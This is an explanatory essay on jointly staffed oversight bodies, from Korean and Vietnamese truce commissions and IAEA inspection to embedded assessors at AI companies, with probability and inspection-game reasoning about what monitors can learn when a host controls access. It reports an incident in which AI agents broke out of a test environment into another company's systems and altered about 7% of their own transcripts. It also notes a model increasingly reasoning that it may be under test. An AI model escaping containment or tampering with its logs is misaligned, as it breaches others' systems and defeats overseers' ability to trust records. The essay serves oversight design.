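# Jointly staffed oversight bodies without independent access to the systems they monitor

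## What is a jointly staffed oversight body, and what counts as independent access?

A jointly staffed oversight body has staff from two or more states or organisations and checks whether a state, an armed group or a company is keeping to an agreement or to its own public claims. The oldest examples supervise truces. The United Nations sent its first mission, the Truce Supervision Organization, to watch the ceasefire between Israel and its neighbours in 1948. *Monitoring and Verification* (2023), a short guide from ZIF, the German centre for peace operations, lists successors in Kashmir, Cyprus, the Golan Heights and Ukraine. Arms control also produced inspectorates. The newest examples work inside companies that build artificial intelligence. In March 2026, one staff member from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal safeguards.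 *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first assessment of its kind.

Nearly all of these bodies work in places or computer systems that someone else controls. The observers need a visa, a road, a vehicle, a password or a willing witness, and often only the party they are watching can provide it. What they can find out depends on the terms on which they get access.

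### Hosts, charters and verification

The *host* is the state, armed party or company that controls the place or system being monitored. A truce usually has two hosts, one on each side of the line, while an assessment of an AI company has one. The *charter* is the treaty, mandate, law or contract that sets out the body's tasks and rights. An *access right* is any provision that entitles the body to enter, move, inspect, copy data or interview people.

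A body has *independent access* when it can, in practice, choose what to examine and obtain the evidence without the host's case-by-case permission or help. A right on paper does not guarantee this. *U.N. Peacekeeping & Host-State Consent* (Sebastián and Gorur, 2018) describes how host governments obstruct peacekeepers' movement despite signing agreements with the UN that cover freedom of movement.

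Monitoring and verification are different tasks, though practitioners use the two words almost as a single phrase. *Ceasefire Verification and Monitoring*, a training paper from PILPG, a group that advises on peace negotiations, uses *verification* to mean the technical check of specific terms. A small team, usually of military specialists, establishes whether, for example, heavy weapons have moved or an air base has shut down. *Monitoring* is the general observation of behaviour that bears on the ceasefire. It often takes a large force, which may include civilians from the affected communities, and it can extend to propaganda, human rights or the restoration of internet service. Official names do not always follow this usage. The Kosovo Verification Mission of 1998–99, for example, had more than 1,000 civilian observers, which seems closer to monitoring.

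PILPG's distinction concerns the task and does not specify where the evidence comes from. Suppose a government drives a team of specialists to a depot on a day it chose, and the depot is empty. The team has made a technical check of a specific term, but it has learned little that the government did not want it to learn. For oversight, it is therefore more useful to define verification more strictly, as testing a host's claim against evidence that the host could not have freely shaped. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) applies the same idea to AI. It was published by Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, and it proposes building assessments around verifying or falsifying a developer's safety claims.

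### Three ways of staffing a joint body

In the first arrangement, the monitored parties staff the body themselves. The *Armistice Agreement for the Restoration of the South Korean State* (1953), which halted the Korean War, created a Military Armistice Commission of ten senior officers, five from each side, with no chairman. Its observer teams were also split evenly between the sides. PILPG sees an advantage in such arrangements because the parties begin to take joint responsibility for their own security. But parties to a conflict tend to prefer narrow agreements that cover certain military actions and leave out matters such as the protection of civilians.

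In the second arrangement, each side nominates third countries to staff the body. The same armistice set up a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission, for which the UN Command named Sweden and Switzerland, and the North Korean and Chinese commanders named Poland and Czechoslovakia. "Neutral" meant only that a country's combat forces had not fought in Korea, so a nominee could still favor one side. With two seats each, neither side's nominees could outvote the other's.

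In the third kind, outside organisations work beside the host's own staff. In July and August 2026, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating how the company's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves) had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Outside evaluators who work this way, inside the company and with access to some of its internal systems and staff, are called *embedded assessors*. OpenAI announced its first group of them, from four organisations, in November 2026.

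This third kind, made up of an AI company's assessors, lacks the adversaries that both Korean commissions had among their members. When two hostile armies share a commission, each side's members have strong reason to ask for a second look at the other side's conduct. The company's assessors have their professional standards and reputation to motivate them, but they may also want to be invited back.

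### The seven parts of access

There are at least seven kinds of access, and a host can grant an oversight body some of them while withholding the rest.

- Entry. States must consent to each individual inspector whom the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN system's nuclear watchdog, designates for them, as Charnock and colleagues note.
- Movement. In Korea the neutral inspection teams were to reach the ports of entry over main routes that both sides had agreed, under the *Armistice Agreement for the Restoration of the South Korean State*.
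- Choice of what to inspect. The nuclear inspectors' access covers only agreed "strategic points" within facilities that the state has declared, in Charnock and colleagues' summary of the rules.
- Instruments. A government can delay or block equipment on its way to a peacekeeping mission, Sebastián and Gorur warn.
- Interviews. If an OpenAI employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo Research's assessors, they must bring the company in before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).
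- Copying and removing data. In American patent cases the other side's reviewers may read source code on the owner's secured computers and take no copies away, another practice that Charnock and colleagues cite.
- Publication. A developer that commissions an "external" audit of its AI system may be able to veto the release of bad results, a problem that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) draws from research on early audits.

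Some of the seven look different in software. A truce observer's instrument is a drone or an acoustic sensor, while an AI assessor's is the ability to put their own questions to the model and run tests on the company's systems, with enough computing power to do so. Movement depends on accounts and permissions, so an assessor may be in the right building all week without being able to log in to the systems.

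There are often good reasons for limits of this sort. An inspector who takes industrial secrets, or whose laptop is hacked, does real damage, and other industries have long had precautions against this. The European Central Bank's inspectors, for example, get a lockable room in the bank they are examining and read-only access to the relevant systems. Independence depends on who sets the limits, and by what rule. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors receive whatever they request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, and that the developer then share the reason. Under that rule the developer still controls access, but there is a record of each refusal that the assessors can report.

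Legal status and funding are a separate question from access, although most definitions of independence start with them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. The financial conditions are fairly easy to meet. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which AI companies meter the use of their models. A nonprofit that takes no money from a company still cannot test the company's unreleased model after the company closes its account. By contrast, METR was able to evaluate two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in early 2025 without any company involvement because DeepSeek had published them for anyone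 to download.

The operational half is much harder, and even bodies with far more legal standing than a nonprofit have the same gap. The IAEA is an intergovernmental organisation with its own budget, but a state can still reject one of its inspectors. Members of the Korean neutral commission were to have privileges equivalent to those of diplomats, and the two sides split its costs equally, but the commanders it supervised had to provide its transport and communications. OpenAI let in METR and Redwood Research, and they could put questions to the company. According to Charnock and colleagues, they could not query the model involved in the incident or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

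To call a body "independent", we therefore need to say in what respect, such as its funding, its entry to sites, or its choice of what to inspect. A body can be independent in several respects but not in the one its task most requires. For example, a team can count tanks without interviews, but it needs them to find out whether managers ignored a warning.

### Host consent

Each refusal reflects the host's attitude to being watched at all. The fullest account of that attitude comes from peacekeeping. Sebastián and Gorur, writing for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, divide a host state's consent into three elements: acquiescence to the mission's presence, acceptance of its mandate, and commitment to the political process it is there to support. The first is largely a legal matter, while the other two are political and more tenuous.

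Formally, a government either consents or does not, but in practice the strength of its consent depends on the combination of the three elements. Consent is strong when all three are present, weak when the government accepts the mission's presence but the other two are uncertain, and compromised when all three are in doubt. Sebastián and Gorur give Côte d'Ivoire in 2004 as an example of weak consent. President Laurent Gbagbo valued the French and UN troops as a buffer against the rebels, but he regarded the peace agreement they had come to support as an affront to his constitutional authority. In 2018 Sebastián and Gorur classed consent to the missions in the Democratic Republic of Congo, South Sudan and Darfur as compromised. Such missions can carry out the tasks that suit the government but meet obstruction in the others, so they may end up strengthening the authorities whose conduct they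 report on. The government can also use the threat of expulsion to quiet criticism.

A host can also weaken oversight before it begins. During long negotiations in 2007, the government of Chad added several restrictions to the mandate of a proposed mission, while France and other members of the Security Council lowered their ambitions to get Chad's agreement. Such a mission may later meet little obstruction because its mandate leaves out the tasks the host would have obstructed.

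Acquiescence to presence works in almost the same way when the host is a company. The company owns the offices and the accounts, and unless a law gives them a right of access, the assessors are there by invitation. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw from an assessment before the findings come out. The legal basis is different, though, because a state's consent rests on its sovereignty, while a company's rests on property and contract, which a legislature can override, as it has for bank examiners and meat inspectors.

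Acceptance of the mandate also carries over, and most of the bargaining is over the mandate. A company can welcome assessors but agree to only a narrow set of questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be narrower in scope than METR had proposed. The UN's distinction between strategic consent from leaders and local consent from people on the ground is also useful here, because a chief executive may promise access that the security team, lawyers and engineers then have to grant, one permission at a time.

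Commitment to the political process has no exact equivalent for a company, because it has no peace settlement to honour and no former enemy who will notice if it stops trying. The nearest counterpart is a willingness to act on what the assessors find. Charnock and colleagues suggest two signs of this willingness: a named senior employee who answers for the company's response, and a published follow-up that sets out which recommendations the company will adopt. A company that admits assessors and accepts a broad mandate but does not act on the results would count, in Stimson's terms, as a host with weak consent.

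### What there is to inspect in an AI company

An AI model is a very large file of numbers called *weights*, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model saved at one point in its training. Training data are the texts and other material the model learns from, along with practice tasks and the automatic graders that score its attempts. A badly built grader can reward cheating. Logs, or transcripts, record what a model wrote and which commands it ran. Monitoring systems here are programs, often AI models themselves, that read this activity and flag anything suspicious for review. Staff know how all of this works in practice and where it tends to fail. Data centres hold the chips on which companies train and run their models. They are the most like a traditional inspection site, with a fence,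 a power supply and equipment that inspectors can count.

OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, includes checkpoints, source code, data, monitoring systems, documentation and discussions with staff. It does not mention data centres. Access to a checkpoint does not necessarily give assessors the weights, since a company can let them send questions to a saved model over a network without handing over the file.

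The earlier checkpoints matter because testing a finished model may not reveal how it behaved during training. Outside evaluators have mostly tested the last checkpoint, shortly before release, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise inside the company long before then. Behaviour also shifts during training. In one study that Charnock and colleagues cite, the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 model mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20% over a single stretch of training. An assessor who saw only the end of that stretch would not know about the increase.

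An AI agent with the right permissions can interfere with the record of what it did, a problem that truce observers do not face when they check a depot's inventory. METR and Redwood Research found that such interference had affected roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed from the Hugging Face incident, so that the recorded commands no longer matched the agents' actual ones. The company had not falsified these records, and its own engineers would have been misled by the same transcripts.

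## What can monitors conclude when the host chooses what they see?

Monitors usually see only part of what they oversee. A clean result from that part can be strong evidence of compliance or no evidence at all, depending on who picked it, and probability theory can quantify the difference. Suppose a host has 100 sites, five of which break the agreement, and monitors have time to visit 20. The sites could equally be vehicles, laboratories or the stored transcripts of an AI agent's work.

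### Random inspection

Suppose that the monitors draw the 20 sites by lot, and that an inspector who reaches a violation always recognises it. Write N for the number of sites, d for the number in violation and n for the number of inspections. The monitors could draw C(N, n) different sets of n sites, where C stands for the number of combinations, and the lot makes every set equally likely. Exactly C(N−d, n) of those sets contain only clean sites. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore:

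P = 1 − C(N−d, n) / C(N, n)

In the example, the first violation has an 80 in 100 chance of being at a site the monitors don't visit. If they miss that one, the second has a 79 in 99 chance of being missed too, and so on. The chance that they miss all five is 80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96, or about 0.32. The monitors therefore have about a 68% chance of finding at least one violation, although they visit only a fifth of the sites.

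Nuclear inspectors use the same calculation, which Bevill, Krieger and colleagues set out in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (2021). Here a "defective item" is typically a container from which someone has taken nuclear material and covered the loss by overstating what is left. Inspectors often choose the chance of detection they want, then calculate how many visits it requires. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists 20%, 50% and 90% as common levels, which require 5, 13 and 37 visits in the example.

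Drawing lots also means that the host gains nothing by choosing where to put its violations, since any five sites out of the 100 have the same 68% chance of exposure. This is no longer true if some kinds of site get less attention than others and the host knows it. Bevill and colleagues therefore assume that a thief will spread the theft in whatever way is hardest to detect. In one of their examples, which uses made-up but realistic figures, a uranium plant has 1,800 cylinders and the inspectors measure 137 of them. A thief who wants roughly enough material for a bomb does best by taking some from the depleted uranium and some from the enriched, which leaves only an 11.2% chance of detection.

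Inspectors can also miss a violation at a site they visit. If they notice it only half the time, the 68% falls to 41%. An assessor who drew one of the altered transcripts from the Hugging Face incident could miss the problem in the same way.

### What a clean result says about the host

The detection formula assumes the host is violating, but the monitors want to know whether it is. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a violation after a clean result equals the share of all clean results that come from violating hosts.

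Suppose the monitors initially believe there is a 20% chance that this host is violating. Among 1,000 such hosts, 200 would be violating and 800 compliant. All 800 compliant hosts would pass a random inspection, and so would about 64 of the violating ones (32% of 200). A clean result therefore lowers the probability that the host is violating to 64/864, or about 7%.

What monitors can conclude depends a lot on the size of the violation. The figures below use the same 100 sites, 20 random visits and 20% starting point, and vary only the number of sites where a violating host would break the rules.

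| Sites in violation | Chance that the monitors find one | Probability that the host is violating, after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 17% |
| 2 | 36% | 14% |
| 5 | 68% | 7% |
| 10 | 90% | 2% |

Random inspections are good at ruling out widespread cheating but poor at ruling out a single hidden facility. A fixed number of violations is also harder to detect when there are more sites. If five of 1,000 sites were in violation, 20 random visits would find at least one of them only about 10% of the time.

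The 20% is only a starting guess, and a sceptic might begin at 50%. The same clean inspection would lower the sceptic's estimate to 24%. Both observers use the same ratio between the chance of a clean result from a violating host (32%) and from a compliant one (100%). The further this ratio is below one, the more a clean result should reassure either of them.

### Steered visits and withheld sites

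If the host chooses the 20 sites and a violating host can always steer the monitors to clean ones, it passes every inspection, just as a compliant host does. The likelihood ratio is then one, and the probability of a violation stays at 20%. Three clean inspections would bring it below 1% if the sites were drawn at random each time, but it remains at 20% if the host picks them. The sceptic who began at 50% also stays there.

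Steering is often imperfect. Weather may disrupt a host's plans even if it controls the roads, and a host may brief its managers without briefing the night shift. If a violating host steers only half of the inspections and the rest are effectively random, a clean result lowers the probability of a violation to 14%. Monitors who suspect steering can therefore still learn something if they have some idea of how often it fails.

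Letting the host exclude some sites can do as much damage as letting it control the whole itinerary. Suppose the host allows free access to 90 sites and withholds ten, perhaps for reasons of military or commercial secrecy. A violating host can put all five violations among the ten. The monitors could then inspect all of the other 90, far more than the original 20, and find nothing. They could truthfully report visiting 90% of the sites, but the probability would still be 20%.

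The damage comes from the host choosing which ten sites to withhold. If the monitors had excluded ten sites at random, the chance that all five violations were among them would be about one in 300,000. The number of sites the host can withhold also matters. A host that can withhold only three must leave at least two of its five violations at sites the monitors can inspect, where a full search would find them. This limit gives little protection for software, since a single closed server may have room for everything the company wants to hide.

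Monitors can still learn from a guided visit. If they find a violation on a tour that the host arranged, they can give the finding full weight, because the host had every reason to prevent it. A host can also prove that something exists by showing it. A company that claims to have built a system for monitoring its AI agents can demonstrate the system to assessors at a time of its own choosing, and they will know that it exists. Whether the model they see is also the one the company runs is harder to establish. But the company cannot prove by demonstration that no agent ever got around the system, because that claim also covers the cases it did not show.

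### Refusal as evidence

A host's refusal is also evidence, and Bayes' rule applies to it in the same way. Suppose that violating hosts refuse a certain request 90% of the time and compliant hosts refuse it 30% of the time. Of the 1,000 hosts, 180 violating and 240 compliant ones refuse. One refusal therefore raises the probability of a violation from 20% to 180/420, or about 43%.

That is a large increase, but most of the hosts that refused are still compliant, so monitors who announced a violation after every refusal would be wrong more often than right. The IAEA usually sets its statistical tests to raise a false alarm in only about 1% of cases where nothing is missing, which gives some idea of how far a refusal falls short of the evidence needed for a finding. It is better to treat a refusal as a reason to look further. Under the IAEA's rules, the agency may seek a special inspection,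 with access to additional places or information, if it considers the state's explanations inadequate.

Several refusals may not be much stronger evidence than one. If each refusal were independent of the last, a second would raise the probability from 43% to 69%. But a company whose lawyers have a standing rule against showing source code will refuse ten times for the same reason, so ten refusals are about as much evidence as one.

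In the example, only 20 of the violating hosts and 560 of the compliant ones agree to the requested access, so agreement alone lowers the probability of a violation to about 3%, even before a visit. This holds only if the access could have exposed a violation. A violating host that can steer the visit has no reason to refuse, so its agreement gives the monitors no information. A company's willingness to admit assessors is therefore more reassuring the more those assessors could find.

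### Does silence reveal bad news?

Economists have taken this reasoning further. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) modelled a salesman who knows the quality of his product and may report or conceal any fact about it, but may not lie. Milgrom showed that in equilibrium the salesman discloses everything that matters to the buyer, not only the good facts. He credited essentially the same argument to a 1980 working paper by Sanford Grossman.

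The argument works by elimination. A host that has between zero and five violations and can prove the true number will do so at once if it has none. The monitors can then infer that a silent host has at least one. A host with one would otherwise be taken for an average member of the group with one to five, so it also proves its number. The host with two is now the best of those still silent, and it discloses for the same reason. This continues until only the host with five is left. It has nothing to gain by speaking, but the monitors can infer its number from its silence. Monitors who always assume the worst of a silent host would thus learn the true number without any right of entry.

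Joint bodies would hardly need access rights if this held in practice, but the conclusion depends on strong premises, one of which Milgrom acknowledged. In his model, the buyer can verify both each fact the salesman reports and the statement "I have reported everything I know", so the buyer can tell when something is missing. Milgrom suggested studying the case where the buyer cannot verify how many facts the salesman has, but did not pursue it.

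He did examine the case where the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything else is no better than the worst of them. The buyer still learns something if the facts come in many grades, but a monitor learns very little this way when each site is simply clean or in violation. A host that may show any 20 of its 100 sites will show 20 clean ones, even if the other 80 are in violation.

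In oversight the argument also meets at least three difficulties that are not in the salesman's story.

Compliant hosts have legitimate secrets too. If protecting a secret matters more to a compliant host than avoiding suspicion, it stays silent, and the process of elimination stops because monitors can't distinguish its silence from a violating host's. How much a refusal reveals then depends mostly on how often compliant hosts refuse. If only 5% of them refused, one refusal would raise the probability of a violation from 20% to 82%. If 60% refused, it would rise to just 27%, and at 90% a refusal would carry no information. I would not treat these rates as fixed, because a violating host that knows how monitors interpret refusals may accept the visit and try to steer what they see.

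Protections for secrets, such as a locked reading room or a rule against copying, also help monitors interpret refusals. They make it easier for a compliant host to grant access, so a refusal despite them is stronger evidence that the host is not complying.

Refusals may also go unpublished. Suppose the monitors draw 20 sites, one of them is in violation, and the host refuses access to that one. The monitors visit the other 19 and find nothing. If the published report lists only those 19 visits, a reader who takes them for the whole draw will put the probability of a violation at about 8%, almost the same as after a fully clean inspection. The monitors know about the refusal, but the parliament, the other army and the public do not. Outsiders can treat a host's silence as evidence only if they know the monitors asked, so the charter's rules on publishing refusals affect what they can infer.

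Finally, monitors may not know what exists. The detection formula needs a complete list of sites, and the host often supplies the list. If three of the five violations are at places that are not on it, the chance of finding at least one of the other two among the 100 listed sites is 36%. If all five are off the list, the chance is zero. The host does not have to refuse any request, because monitors won't ask to see a depot or an unreleased model they have never heard of. When a host says that it kept no records of a certain kind, this may be true, so monitors cannot safely assume that it is hiding something.

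### Unpredictability and advance notice

Even with a complete list and a right to visit every site, monitors can lose much of their advantage if the host knows when they are coming. Game theorists study this problem with *inspection games*. *Inspection games in arms control and disarmament* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines these as models of an inspector who checks whether someone is meeting a legal obligation they may want to break. An early example is *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), written for RAND, an American research organisation. Dresher had in mind cases such as limits on military production and a ban on nuclear tests, where inspectors could check only some of the suspicious events.

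*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) explains and extends Dresher's game, in which the inspector has fewer inspections than periods to cover. The host can count the inspections and chooses when, if ever, to cheat. The smallest version has two months and one inspection. In this example, the host's payoff is +1 for cheating successfully, −1 for getting caught, and 0 for complying.

If the host knows the date of the inspector's only visit, it cheats in the other month and gains 1 for certain. If the inspector chooses the month by coin toss, the host can wait through the first month. Half the time it will see the inspector use up the visit, which leaves the second month free, so its average gain is one half. The inspector does best by visiting in the first month with a probability of one third, which reduces the host's average gain to one third without any extra visits. A host that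 cheats in the first month then gains 1 two times in three and loses 1 when caught, for an average gain of one third. A host that waits finds the second month free one time in three, for the same average gain.

A joint body can publish the odds of an inspection, as long as it keeps the result of the draw secret. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) discusses "leadership", in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. In von Stengel's version, the inspector commits to a random schedule, and the host complies as long as any inspections remain. After the last inspection the host is free to cheat, which is a reason not to give monitors a small fixed quota of visits that the host can count down.

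Advance notice lets the host remove evidence from the selected sites before the monitors arrive. How much this lowers the chance of detection depends on how long the evidence lasts, which the IAEA includes in its definition of detection probability for events. Suppose the monitors in the 100-site example must name their 20 sites two days ahead. If the host can clear three of its five violations in that time, the monitors can find only the other two, and the chance of detection drops from 68% to 36%. If a week's notice is enough to clear all five, the chance drops to zero. A clean result then means no more than if the host had chosen the sites, even though the monitors chose them at random and the host refused nothing.

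Hosts can hide some violations more easily than others. A host can drive a truck away overnight, but it will struggle to move a reactor. Digital evidence also varies, because an engineer can delete a log in seconds but the company cannot tamper with a copy the assessors already hold.

Short notice also causes problems, since hosts need time to arrange escorts and put away unrelated secrets. The IAEA compromises. Under its standard agreements, it may carry out a portion of its routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling. It can also inspect several facilities at about the same time, so that a state cannot "borrow" material from one plant to fill a gap at another and have it counted twice. At plants that make nuclear fuel, the operator has to commit to its figures before it knows whether anyone will check them. It files its operating data in an electronic "mailbox"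 in near real time, and inspectors arrive at short notice on randomly chosen days to compare the plant with the entries.

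## How have joint monitoring missions worked when the host controlled their movement?

Truce supervision provides the longest record of joint bodies that depended on the parties they were watching. The missions in Korea, Vietnam, Eritrea, Ukraine and Gaza ran into two problems. Some drew their staff from rival camps who could not agree on what they had seen, and some could not reach the places that mattered, however well their staff got on. Several had both problems, which makes it easy to attribute a failure to the wrong one.

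### Korea: inspection teams at ten ports

The 1953 armistice in Korea was meant to freeze the strength of the armies there. Each side could rotate its soldiers and replace worn-out aircraft, armoured vehicles, weapons and ammunition piece for piece, but only through five named ports of entry in the North and five in the South. The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission was to watch these ports. The commission was split evenly, with Sweden and Switzerland on one side and Poland and Czechoslovakia on the other, and so were its 20 inspection teams. Ten teams were stationed at the ports. The other ten were mobile, and either side could request an investigation of a suspected violation elsewhere.

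Although the armistice promised the teams full convenience of movement around the ports and along the agreed routes, the teams depended on the two commands for transport. They could examine cargo closely enough to tell whether it was a reinforcement, but could not examine a weapon's secret features.

Because the posts were fixed, each host always knew where most inspectors were. This mattered more in the North. The UN Command's supplies came by sea and air, largely through a few big ports in the South where the teams could count them. North Korea has a long land border with China and could bring in trains or aircraft where no team was stationed. The UN Command accused it of building a jet air force this way, and Swedish and Swiss officers complained that their teams in the North had almost nothing to inspect.

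The commission could not settle the accusation. Polish and Czechoslovak officers tended to press for thorough inspections in the South and resist them in the North, and with two votes on each side, nobody could break a tie. The two sides submitted contradictory reports. By 1955 Sweden and Switzerland wanted to shrink or dissolve the commission. South Korea's government wanted the Polish and Czechoslovak officers out of the country, and crowds demonstrated outside the teams' quarters.

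On 31 May 1956 the UN Command announced it was suspending inspections in its territory, citing violations by the North and obstruction by the Polish and Czechoslovak members. The teams in the southern ports left in June, and those in the North also withdrew. From then on the commission sat at Panmunjom, on the ceasefire line, and worked from figures the two commands chose to send it. A year later the UN Command declared that it no longer considered itself bound by the limits on new weapons, and in early 1958 the United States brought nuclear-capable weapons into the South.

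The commission has never formally ended. North Korea forced out the Czech delegation in 1993 and the Polish one in 1995, but small Swedish and Swiss delegations are still at Panmunjom.

### Vietnam: majority votes, then unanimity

The Geneva agreement of July 1954 ended the war between France and the communist-led Viet Minh and divided Vietnam at a ceasefire line. Its supervisory commission consisted of India, Canada and Poland, with India as chair. With three members, the commission could decide most questions by majority. The agreement required unanimity on the most dangerous ones, such as an incursion by one side's forces into the other's zone, but members who disagreed could still submit majority and minority reports.

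The commission had 14 fixed posts, seven in each half of the country. Its mobile teams could move freely in zones along the frontiers, the coast and the ceasefire line, but elsewhere they needed the consent of the local command. They also relied on the local authorities for escorts and much of their transport. South Vietnam's government had not signed the agreement, and after the French left in 1956 it controlled the teams' access in the South.

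The commission did its best work in the first ten months, when both armies wanted to complete the exchange of territory. It supervised their withdrawal to opposite sides of the line and the movement of hundreds of thousands of civilians. It was less effective at supervising the ban on new weapons and foreign troops, because both governments came to want them.

In a special report of June 1962, India and Canada outvoted Poland and found both halves of Vietnam in breach of the agreement. North Vietnam had sent armed men and supplies into the South, and South Vietnam had accepted more American military aid than the agreement allowed. The voting rule made a finding possible without Poland's consent, but the evidence was thin. In the South, the teams had seen war material arrive, including aircraft carriers with helicopters on board, but the authorities would not let them inspect it, so they could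 not determine the quantity. The men and supplies from the North had mostly come overland, far from any fixed post, and the finding against the North relied largely on complaints and supporting material from its enemy, the South Vietnamese government.

After American bombing of North Vietnam began in February 1965, Hanoi asked the commission to withdraw its fixed teams there, saying it could not guarantee their safety. The commission continued, with little to do, until another commission replaced it.

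The Paris Agreement of January 1973, under which American forces left Vietnam, created the second commission. Its 1,160 staff came from Canada, Hungary, Indonesia and Poland. The agreement promised the commission the freedom of movement reasonably needed for observation, but also required it to act unanimously. If the four members could not agree, they could send their separate views to the parties, but these did not count as commission reports.

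The International Commission of Control and Supervision in Vietnam relied on the parties for transport, security guarantees and liaison officers to escort its teams, and it had little presence in areas that communist forces held. In April 1973 a missile brought down a commission helicopter over one of these areas, killing all nine people aboard. The Hungarian and Polish delegations repeatedly declined to join investigations or endorse findings that might embarrass North Vietnam and its southern allies. The Canadians responded with what they called an "open mouth" policy, disclosing to the press information that the commission would not release.

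Canada, which had joined on a trial basis, announced in May 1973 that it would leave. Its delegation was gone by the end of July, and Iran took its place. The commission was still in Saigon when North Vietnamese troops captured the city in April 1975.

### Deadlock and lack of access

The two Vietnam commissions help to show the difference between a failure of access, when no member has seen the evidence, and a deadlock, when at least one member has seen it but the body cannot report it. In 1962 a majority was willing to condemn both sides, so quantities were missing from the commission's report because the authorities had refused inspections. In 1973 the Canadians sometimes had evidence of North Vietnamese infiltration, but two of the four members would not sign a finding, so more access would not have helped.

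Blocking inspectors' reports can have the same effect on outsiders as steering their visits. In the earlier example, five of 100 sites are in violation, and 20 random visits have a 68% chance of finding at least one. Suppose the inspectors can make those visits, but an ally of the host sits on the commission and blocks every adverse report. No finding is published whether or not the host is violating, so an outsider who began with a 20% suspicion should stay at 20%. The result would be the same if the host steered every visit to a clean site. If the ally blocks only half of the adverse reports, the absence of a finding lowers the suspicion to about 14%, compared with 7% if every finding were published.

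Deadlock is easier to fix than restricted access, at least on paper. A charter can allow majority decisions, or let each member publish what it saw under its own name. The Canadians published without permission, giving outsiders information they would not have received under the unanimity rule. But a better voting rule does not give monitors more access. Even if the Korean commission had had a fifth member with a casting vote, its teams would still have been stationed at ports that the disputed aircraft never used.

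The two problems also make each other worse. If the members must agree before they investigate, an ally of the host can block an investigation, and the host then doesn't have to refuse access itself. When a host does refuse, a divided body struggles to protest. In Korea, the UN Command could cite paralysis within the commission as a reason to end the commission's access altogether.

Including rivals on joint bodies can still help. The Polish and Czechoslovak officers who obstructed work in the North also had the strongest motive to search carefully in the South. Joint staffing has also avoided deadlock elsewhere, as in the nuclear inspectorate that Brazil and Argentina have run together since 1991. The missions in Korea and Vietnam ran into trouble because each camp had a veto while both hosts were breaking the terms, or expected to break them.

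### Eritrea: a helicopter ban and a fuel cut-off

The UN Mission in Ethiopia and Eritrea (UNMEE) shows the effect of lack of access alone, because neither country had staff in its patrols. The two countries had fought a border war from 1998 to 2000. Their ceasefire agreement created a buffer zone 25 kilometres wide, entirely inside Eritrea, which UN troops and military observers from many countries patrolled. Both governments had promised the mission free movement, but Eritrea controlled the roads, the airspace and most of the supplies because the zone was on its soil.

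Eritrea had a serious grievance because Ethiopia refused to hand over the disputed town of Badme, which an international boundary commission had awarded to Eritrea in 2002. From Eritrea's point of view, the UN was guarding a line that the commission's ruling had already replaced, while doing little to make Ethiopia comply. In Sebastián and Gorur's terms, Eritrea still tolerated the mission's presence but was no longer committed to the process the mission supported.

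In October 2005 Eritrea banned the UN mission's helicopters from its airspace and restricted its vehicle patrols at night. Without helicopters, the mission could not observe from the air or fly out wounded soldiers. Remote posts became unsafe to staff, so the mission had to abandon nearly half of them and could then watch less than half of the zone. In December Eritrea ordered the mission's North American and European staff, including Russians, to leave.

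The mission could still report what happened near its remaining posts. In October 2006 it observed Eritrea moving about 1,500 troops and 14 tanks into the zone that was supposed to be free of them. A movement that large is hard to hide even from a depleted mission, but the mission was much more likely to miss smaller ones away from the roads.

Eritrea forced the UN mission out without formally expelling it, by withdrawing one necessity after another. It stopped supplying fuel in December 2007. When the UN tried to move its people and equipment across the border to Ethiopia in February 2008, Eritrean forces blocked most of the vehicles. The troops gathered in Asmara, the capital, and went home from there. The Security Council ended the mission at the end of July.

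### Ukraine: what the charter promised

The largest recent case is the Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine, which the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) ran from 2014 to 2022. The OSCE has 57 participating states, including Russia, Ukraine and the United States, and decides by consensus. It approved the mission on 21 March 2014, just after Russia annexed Crimea and before war began in the eastern regions of Donetsk and Luhansk. The monitors were unarmed civilians. *Presence without Power* (Friedrich and Mackiewicz, 2025), a study that draws on interviews with former mission staff and officials, reports that there were almost 700 monitors from 44 countries toward the end of the mission.

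The charter promised safe and secure access throughout Ukraine. Later in 2014, and again in 2015, the Minsk agreements gave the mission a ceasefire and a withdrawal of heavy weapons to monitor, but did not define the line between the two sides or what counted as a violation. The OSCE never updated the mandate, largely because officials feared that the 57 states would not agree on a new one. Here, the rivalry that had paralysed the Korean teams at the ports affected the OSCE itself, which wrote the mission's instructions.

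The two visible hosts were Ukraine's government, which controlled one side of the line, and Russian-backed armed groups, which controlled the other and which the OSCE called "armed formations". Russia denied that it was a party to the war, so it could take part in OSCE decisions about a conflict it was helping to wage (Härtel, Pisarenko and Umland, *The OSCE's Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine*, 2021).

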